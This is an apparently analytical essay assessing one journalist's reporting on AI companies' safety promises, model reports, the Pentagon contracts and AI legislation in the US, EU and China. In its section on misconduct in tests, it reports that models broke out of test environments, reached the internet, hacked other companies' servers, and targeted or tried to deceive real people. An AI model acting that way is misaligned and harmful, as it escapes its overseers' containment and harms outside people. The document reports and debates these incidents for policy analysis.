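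Scoring companies on what they disclose can also make them look better than they are. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, in many cases because they had no models that make them. Five months before the cut-off, Stein-Perlman had accused OpenAI of failing its commitment on bug bounties, yet it lost no points there. OpenAI may have improved its programme in between, or the test may have been easier than his.

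Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points on public reporting, the commitment for which the method works best. By the researchers' criteria, it had not adequately reported its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. Hashim's best-known story about a broken promise concerns the same commitment.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. In that week's Transformer briefing, Hashim called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and said it broke promises to the US government.

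He began with the White House text, in which Google had promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were supposed to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. At Seoul, Google had again promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities, limits and proper uses, and to be open about how it assessed risks.

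Hashim then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was in scope, because Google's own announcement called it "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". He was right. "The current industry frontier" could mean the best models of July 2023 or the best on the day of release, but the model qualified either way. Yet Google had published no system card or other safety report, and its announcement did not contain the word "safety". OpenAI, Anthropic and even Meta had been publishing system cards.

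Without a report, Hashim wrote, "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. If Google's model was better than theirs, it might also be more dangerous in this respect, and nobody outside Google could tell. Google DeepMind had not replied to Hashim's request for comment when he published.

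Google first responded on 2 April. A spokesperson said in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". In mid-April, three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card. The company said in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said the model was still a "preview" and that a fuller report would follow with the final version.

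Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked detailed results from adversarial testing, and he suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release. He said a more innocent explanation might be that Google had a new policy of holding back results until a model was available to all its users.

### Which promise did Google break?

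Hashim did not mention that the White House text sets no deadline for the reports. On a legalistic reading, Google could hardly break the promise, because it could always say that its report was on the way. But the stated purpose of the reports is for people to understand the known abilities and limits of "the AI systems they use", and people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks without a report. Calling the model a preview doesn't help Google much, since the promise covers "public releases" and has no exception for previews.

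On any sensible reading, Google was breaking its White House promise from late March until mid-April 2025. It was probably still breaking part of the promise until it published a longer report in late June, because the April model card left out much of what Google had promised to include. Hashim's accusation was fair, although he presented it as more clear-cut than the promise's wording allows.

The Seoul promises are harder to apply because the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) let companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. But companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess their models. In April, Google would not tell Fortune whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

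In August, sixty British lawmakers took this up in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5, which it could have said in April. The lawmakers also asked Google to publish its reports on a fixed timetable and to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Those two changes would have settled most of the dispute about the White House promise.

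If Google's account is true, it did test the model, and Hashim's worst fear was mistaken. But he had claimed only that outsiders couldn't know whether it had, which was true in March 2025.

### OpenAI's reports and its critics inside

Hashim noted in the same article that OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without a system card. OpenAI gave him some information about its safety tests when he asked, and it published the card weeks after the release.

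In April 2025 OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, because it was "not a frontier model" and the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That defence works only if the frontier in the White House text moves as models improve. If it is fixed at the best models of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was almost certainly covered, since OpenAI was advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

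In her 2024 review, Bye cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o through its internal safety tests in a week. A whistleblower from OpenAI's staff told the Post that employees had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." Bye included no reply from OpenAI. The account is damning if true, but the White House text sets no minimum period for testing, so a rushed week might still have complied.

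Hashim also covered OpenAI's internal conflicts. In November 2024 he reported in Transformer on the resignation of Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who said it had become "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world". The next day Hashim wrote about emails in which two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had questioned the intentions of Sam Altman, now the chief executive, as early as 2017. A month earlier, Bye had reported experts' fears that OpenAI's charitable arm would not get a fair price when OpenAI became a for-profit company. These stories explain why some insiders distrusted OpenAI's leaders, but they aren't evidence that the company broke a particular safety promise.

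### OpenAI's "red lines" at the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal shortly afterwards.

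In *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, published in Transformer on 2 March, Hashim argued that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon might not protect Americans from mass surveillance. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had broken down largely over data that companies sell, such as records of where people's phones have been. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to carry out domestic surveillance. Hashim pointed out that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. The National Security Agency, also part of the Pentagon, confirmed in 2024 that it bought browsing data.

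He then pointed out three weaknesses in the one clause OpenAI had quoted, which bans "unconstrained monitoring of US persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Data that anyone can buy may not count as private. Almost any limit would make monitoring "constrained". The last phrase ties the ban to the same laws the agencies already cite to justify buying data.

OpenAI's staff replied to Hashim and others. Mulligan admitted that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but said the contract included a binding ban on mass domestic surveillance. She did not reply when Hashim asked where the contract said so. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the Pentagon agreed with the company that the deal barred bulk analysis of Americans' data, and that more details would follow. A spokesperson told The Verge that the Pentagon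 could not use the system to analyse such data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". OpenAI also said that it controlled the technical safeguards and would have its own engineers working with the Pentagon.

Hashim's criticism of the clause is convincing, and he was right about what the agencies had been buying. But neither he nor the public had seen the whole contract, so he could show only that OpenAI had failed to back up its claim, and "mirage" was too strong a word. His case against the technical safeguards is weaker. He argued that the Pentagon could jailbreak the models or pressure OpenAI into removing a safeguard. A government willing to do that could also ignore a strict contract, including the one Anthropic wanted. His better point, which he took from the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, was that OpenAI had agreed to all lawful uses, and nobody outside knew which term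 would take precedence if a safeguard blocked a lawful use.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Critics of Transformer's donors accuse them of favouring Anthropic. Three days before the Pentagon article, in the lead item of Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Hashim called the company's stand "principled" and "admirable". But he also criticised Anthropic for weakening its safety framework by dropping its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe.

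Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Hashim that the company had hoped its original promise would lead to a treaty or a law, but that had not happened. He said that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would lose its credibility on the risks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy, wrote that the old promises had pressured staff to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, without making anyone much safer. Anthropic said it would still keep to the original terms if it had a substantial lead over its rivals.

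Hashim accepted that this made sense on its own terms, because if OpenAI is going to release a dangerous model anyway, a similar one from Anthropic adds little danger. But he objected to Anthropic's claim that it "cannot" commit to certain steps alone, when it meant that it would not. He concluded that voluntary commitments "simply won't work".

He could have made a stronger argument from the Seoul text. In it, Anthropic and the other signatories promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. A policy that lets a company go ahead because its rivals are doing so is hard to reconcile with that promise. The text does allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did, but this exception makes the promise much weaker.

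OpenAI had moved in this direction before Anthropic. In April 2025 it revised its framework to say it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. By March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, judged in AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing models they considered highly dangerous.

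Hashim's conclusion is too sweeping. Anthropic kept two voluntary limits on military use, despite the Pentagon's threats to its business, in the same week that it dropped the promise that would have let competitors overtake it. That suggests voluntary promises are weakest when keeping them means falling behind, which is also when a promise to pause would matter most.

### Misconduct in tests, and talk of slowing down

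In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken out of test environments, reached the internet and hacked other companies' servers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from both companies had targeted real people and organisations during its tests. The institute had given at least one of the models internet access, and it urged readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

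In response, Hashim argued in Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* that companies need better testing practices. He also argued that they should solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, before training more powerful systems.

The incidents support his first demand. A model from Meta also hacked another company, and Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* cited reports that an outside evaluator, Irregular, had set up the test environment incorrectly. Irregular had also worked with Anthropic, and a spokesperson said the same fault caused the incident Anthropic had disclosed. In Fortune, Ahmed (2026) objected to saying that models were "going rogue" when companies had failed to set the limits they should have. The Washington Post's editors preferred "lab leak" to "escape" for the same reason. But poor containment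 does not explain why models tried to deceive real people, and Hashim bases his demand about alignment on that kind of behaviour.

A few days earlier, on 31 July, Hashim had suggested in *The AI slowdown is coming* that policies once thought impossible might become possible as the risks became real. He granted that this might seem "hopelessly optimistic or naive". The idea had some support inside the companies, where more than 1,200 AI workers had just asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

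Anthropic itself had suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Those conditions resemble Kaplan's reasons for dropping the promise to pause. The suggestion does not oblige Anthropic to slow down until other companies agree.

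## What does he think governments should do about AI?

Hashim wants governments to make the developers of the most capable AI models test them for catastrophic dangers and let outsiders check the results. His demands have grown. In October 2024 he defended a system that would restrict a model only if tests found it dangerous. By August 2026, after models had broken out of test environments, he wanted companies to solve alignment before training more powerful models.

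### Why not wait until the danger is certain?

In Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from October 2024, Hashim wrote about "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that models lacked but might soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon or enabling catastrophic cyberattacks. He thought models at the time offered such people little more than a Google search did. But if governments check only after a release, they may find the danger too late. They lose little by testing each new generation and finding nothing, so people who disagree about when these abilities will arrive can still agree on testing.

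Events have strengthened this argument, as a risk Hashim had described as anticipated arrived less than two years later. By June 2026 he could point to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed the White House.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, starts from the same uncertainty but reaches the opposite conclusion. He considers the use of AI in bioweapons research a real threat, but he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that adopting the wrong rules too early could lock society into a brittle political and economic order. This is a serious objection to licensing, because the agency and the companies it approved would both have reasons to keep the system going. It is a weaker objection to tests, which would provide some of the knowledge Ball says is missing.

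Hashim opposes leaving the tests to companies because nobody else can tell whether they have done them properly. That was his complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by February 2026 he had given up on voluntary commitments altogether. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, defends them as a step towards law. Governments set broad goals, companies work out how to meet them, and legislators can then make the successful practices compulsory. Courts can also use those practices to judge whether a company was negligent. California's SB 53 followed roughly this path when it required safety policies and model cards that some companies already published. Voluntary promises did some good there, but it took a law to bind companies unwilling to keep them.

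### Compute thresholds

A month after Governor Newsom questioned compute thresholds in vetoing SB 1047, Hashim responded by proposing a two-stage system. A government would set a threshold above the computing power used to train GPT-4 and below the amount expected for GPT-5. Developers would have to test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, hacking and, more speculatively, self-copying. The government would restrict models based only on the results of those tests. If a whole generation of models proved safe, it would raise the threshold.

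Hashim chose computing power as the threshold for testing because the most advanced language models had consistently used the most of it in training, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first. Computing power also tracks cost, so only developers with a lot of money would have to pay for tests. If governments dropped the threshold and measured danger directly, every startup would need expensive evaluations for every new model. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are no use before a model is released.

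Heim and Koessler had reached a similar view in May in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), calling training compute the most suitable measure currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. The AI company Cohere disagreed in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), pointing to growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Hashim had conceded this, and it does not undermine his system, which uses compute to decide which models to test, not to judge which ones are dangerous.

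Dangerous models below the compute threshold are a harder problem. OpenAI had just released o1, which suggested that training compute might no longer be the main determinant of a model's abilities. Hashim proposed also counting the computing power used in reinforcement learning or in running the model, or covering any model with abilities similar to those above the threshold. He admitted that this last clause was "a bit of a fudge". That understates the problem, because somebody would have to test a small model to find out whether its abilities are similar, and the threshold was supposed to save small developers that expense.

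In a footnote, Hashim set aside whether the line should eventually rise to follow the frontier or fall as better algorithms give smaller models the same abilities. The question has become urgent because a line that keeps rising could cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss cheaper models that match it soon afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best models at hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

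Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* noted in July 2025 that Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed regulating companies instead of models. They argued that American law has regulated companies for centuries, and that rules about particular models may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development. Their approach could more easily cover what a company does with a model before releasing it. Hashim was worrying about such pre-release use by 2026.

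### Is AI safety an industry ploy?

Some critics think talk of catastrophic AI serves AI companies. Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, called such talk a dangerous distraction for policymakers. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies' safety evaluations and alignment techniques also give them influence over the law. According to the essay *AGI Hype*, a focus on existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad) distracts regulators from copyright, transparency and the concentration of power.

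Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, noticed that when OpenAI calls for regulation, "There's always a qualifier", such as a threshold that a model must exceed. The qualifier exempts everything the company already sells. She thinks companies know that regulation is coming and support mild rules to head off bolder ones.

Hashim's defence of thresholds partly answers the objection that safety laws would protect large AI companies from competition. With thresholds, the burden would fall on a handful of the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and he argued that scrapping thresholds would entrench those same companies. His reporting on lobbying also supports his case, because an industry that wanted safety laws for protection would be unlikely to have spent so much fighting them.

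West could still be right, since a company can fight a strong law and still prefer a weak one to none. In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint that would make federal evaluation of the most capable models mandatory but would not let the evaluators "approve or block deployments". Hashim accepts that thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as sexual deepfakes and racial bias, and says those need other laws. Legislators could pass both kinds, but West doubts that they will, and the bill Hashim has praised most is some evidence for her view.

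### The best bill, and its price

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim called it the "best, most serious AI safety bill yet".

The draft bill's plan for outside audits impressed Hashim most. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, would get $100 million a year and license independent auditors. Every frontier developer would have to hire one. Under a recent Illinois law, auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. The federal auditors would also judge whether the company was doing enough to prevent a catastrophe, and say what it should change. That would remove the main weakness of a safety framework, which is that the company sets its own standard.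 The draft did not require companies to obey the auditors, but an aide to Trahan told Hashim that the final bill would.

In return, the bill would block state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate "deployment". The sponsors presented this as a narrow rule about frontier safety. Hashim warned that it might override some child-safety laws without an adequate federal replacement, which is close to the trade West fears. States would also be unable to strengthen their own frontier laws, so any improvement would have to come from Congress, where supporters of regulation had won nothing so far.

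Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the trade worthwhile because the federal government would at least start building the institutions it needs. Waiting for a Democratic Congress might produce a better law but would take longer. Hashim treated this argument sympathetically but did not say whether he would take the deal. Several safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the deal. Hashim expected the bill to stall anyway, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms and Republican leaders were sceptical.

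In July Obernolte said the approach to preemption might change, and by August he was pressing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, another of his bills with Trahan. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that the bill's independent verification would give insurers the trusted outside assessment they now lack, making it possible to insure against catastrophic AI risks. The Democrats' sweep in November has weakened Leicht's argument about time, although Trump could veto any stronger law.

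### Was Trump's executive order inevitable?

The day after the 2024 presidential election, Hashim predicted in Transformer that Trump would repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump did on his first day back in office. Hashim has since found more to like in Republican policy than he expected. In July 2025, Transformer published *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an unsigned article that is very probably his. It described bracing for a plan that ignored AI's risks and finding the actual plan "fine".

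That September he gave a mixed review of a bill from Senator Ted Cruz that would let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. In Transformer's *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, he said exemptions could help with outdated rules in fields such as healthcare and finance. But each exemption would last two years and renew by default, up to a total of ten years, which he thought too long for such a fast-moving technology. He also feared the bill could undermine any frontier AI rules that Congress passed later.

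On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which companies would voluntarily share new frontier models with the government for testing. If a model exceeded a classified threshold for hacking ability, the government would have exclusive access to it for up to 30 days, apparently to protect critical infrastructure first.

In Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, Hashim concluded that "you can't not regulate AI". He argued that the opponents of regulation had bet on models never becoming dangerous. Vice-President JD Vance had told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In Hashim's view, an administration full of sceptics had to act after Mythos appeared.

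The order doesn't fit that conclusion well. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that section 3(c) says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. One of Hashim's readers noted that an earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days, not 30. Analysts at the think tank CSIS said in the title of their *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, were still in charge.

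Some opponents of regulation were more worried. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the rejection of licensing but saw signs of a growing government role. Ball called the order a mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

Hashim admitted that the order was voluntary, covered only hacking and might not last, because Trump often changes his mind. But Trump had pulled it at the last minute in May, and three senior officials had to revive it while David Sacks worked against it, so it was hardly inevitable. The episode does suggest that a government will struggle to do nothing about a model it considers a security threat, though its response may fall well short of regulation.

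### The secret framework

The White House finished the detailed rules for this testing in the summer of 2026 and showed them only to a few companies. In August, Hashim wrote in Transformer that the framework was "seriously flawed", based on press reports of its contents. It applied to models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but did not clearly define either. It exempted open-weight models, although the administration was reportedly reconsidering this within days.

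It also encouraged companies to wait until a model was almost ready for release before sharing it, and barred their staff from using the model after that. The AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that companies might therefore keep running earlier, less safe versions internally.

Hashim objected mainly to the secrecy. The government lacks much of the expertise it needs, so outside experts could improve the rules and help check that companies follow them. He also thinks that in a democracy the rules should be public on principle. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is sceptical of regulation, granted that there may be good reason to classify the benchmark the government uses. The best case for some secrecy is that a published test is easier to game. But, as Chilson said, that gives the White House no reason to hide how the programme works.

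The European Union did publish its code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with its AI Act. Transformer's July 2025 briefing on the code, also unsigned and probably by Hashim, was mildly approving. The code requires a safety framework, a risk assessment before release, reports of serious incidents, and outside evaluators for any model that might be riskier than those already on the market. Unlike critics of the American framework, critics of the code could argue from its text. The Future Society, an AI policy group, objected that companies kept "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the burden disproportionate.

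Hashim wanted more than publication. He agreed with Leicht that secrecy will be the default as long as the White House controls AI regulation, so Congress has to take over. Two months earlier he had blamed "Washington's dysfunction" for the poor prospects of the best bill before Congress. Having Congress take over was a sound remedy but, at least in August, a long way off. Meanwhile, Transformer reported that a draft order that would have had frontier developers regulate themselves had circulated in the White House and stalled.

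### Slowing China down while seeking a deal

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and said it would release the model's weights. Some American commentators feared that the United States had lost its lead. Hashim told readers not to panic. By Moonshot's own admission K3 was not at the frontier, and he thought it probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities. (In August Transformer noted reports that K3 had also got onto the internet during a security test. That doesn't prove him wrong, but it makes the judgement less comfortable.)

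He expected Chinese models to become dangerous within about six months. He thought Beijing would then stop releasing their weights, because China would suffer as much as anyone if hackers everywhere had such a model. Reuters had reported that China was considering restrictions on advanced models, and Xi Jinping had just given a speech on the need to tackle AI risks. He therefore saw no need for Washington to rush out more powerful open-weight models of its own.

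Hashim still wanted the United States to slow China's AI development. He wrote that Moonshot had almost certainly trained K3 on American chips and had probably relied partly on distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. He supported measures in a Senate defence bill to enforce chip export controls properly and crack down on distillation. His ultimate goal was an agreement between the two governments to stop certain AI abilities from spreading.

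These aims can be compatible. A country with a lead can give up some of it in a deal, and neither government wants criminals to have the best hacking tools, whoever is ahead. But if China will restrict its dangerous models out of self-interest, as Hashim predicts, the export controls aren't needed for that. Their purpose must then be to preserve the American lead, and he doesn't say what the United States should do with that lead or which controls it should offer to lift. Without such an offer, China could reasonably conclude that the United States means to hold it back whatever China agrees to.

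Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes controls on commercial grounds. In September 2025 it attacked a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. According to Transformer, Nvidia said the bill addressed "a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition worldwide. It dismissed the bill's supporters as "AI doomers". The company has an obvious interest, but controls do give Chinese customers a reason to buy Chinese chips. By April 2026 Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to 55 per cent, and domestic makers had 41 per cent. Controls may still slow China for a few years, but helping its chipmakers find customers would leave Washington with less to bargain with later.

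### Populism and the campaigns for a ban

In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Michaël Trazzi, one of the strikers at DeepMind, asked the company to promise to halt frontier development if the other major developers agreed to do the same.

In October, the Future of Life Institute organised a much larger campaign. Its statement called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which has no byline, disclosed the Institute's gift to Tarbell.

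The article also reported a poll, released with the statement, in which 30 per cent of American adults said that superhuman AI should never be developed. Another 34 per cent wanted it developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Transformer concluded that the divide between the public and the people in charge of AI had "never been clearer". The poll did not measure how much people cared about the issue, and a year later hardly any voters ranked AI as their top concern.

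Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous, and described it as an outright prohibition. That description leaves out the two conditions for lifting the ban, which Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the statement. But the conditions are demanding, and the ban could last indefinitely if scientists never agreed.

In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, from April 2026, Hashim criticised a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would ban new data centres until Congress made AI safe, shared out its profits and protected people from higher electricity bills. Hashim thought the bill was badly designed because it never defined "safe" and relied on export controls to stop AI development from moving abroad, with no plan for a treaty.

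He was more worried about the coalition behind it. Environmental groups and unions have more members and better lobbyists than people who fear extinction, so they will usually win when the two disagree. Sanders had talked at length about AI killing everyone, but Ocasio-Cortez, whom Hashim expected to inherit the movement, used the word "existential" for immigration raids, deepfakes and electricity costs. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir had also accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Even so, Hashim thought it was optimistic, "if not naive", to expect experts to get strong rules through Washington by themselves, and that populism might be the only way to get existential risk onto the agenda.

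A reader who writes about the politics of data centres replied that this was more an opportunity than a problem. The reader argued that most people in the movement want cheap electricity and secure jobs, that neither demand conflicts with preventing a catastrophe, and that safety advocates should earn some trust by supporting those demands. The reader added that election spending by Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, was destroying that trust. Hashim had shown that the two groups were wary of each other, but not that their aims were incompatible.

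The movement's leaders have since moved closer to his position. In August Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for a ban on superintelligence. In September Sanders announced a bill to ban it permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Hashim had asked in April whether the concern would outlast Sanders, and Casar's support suggests it might. But the bill Casar introduced in August would tax AI companies to create jobs, and he told Veronica Irwin that voters' biggest worry about AI is their own and their children's economic future.
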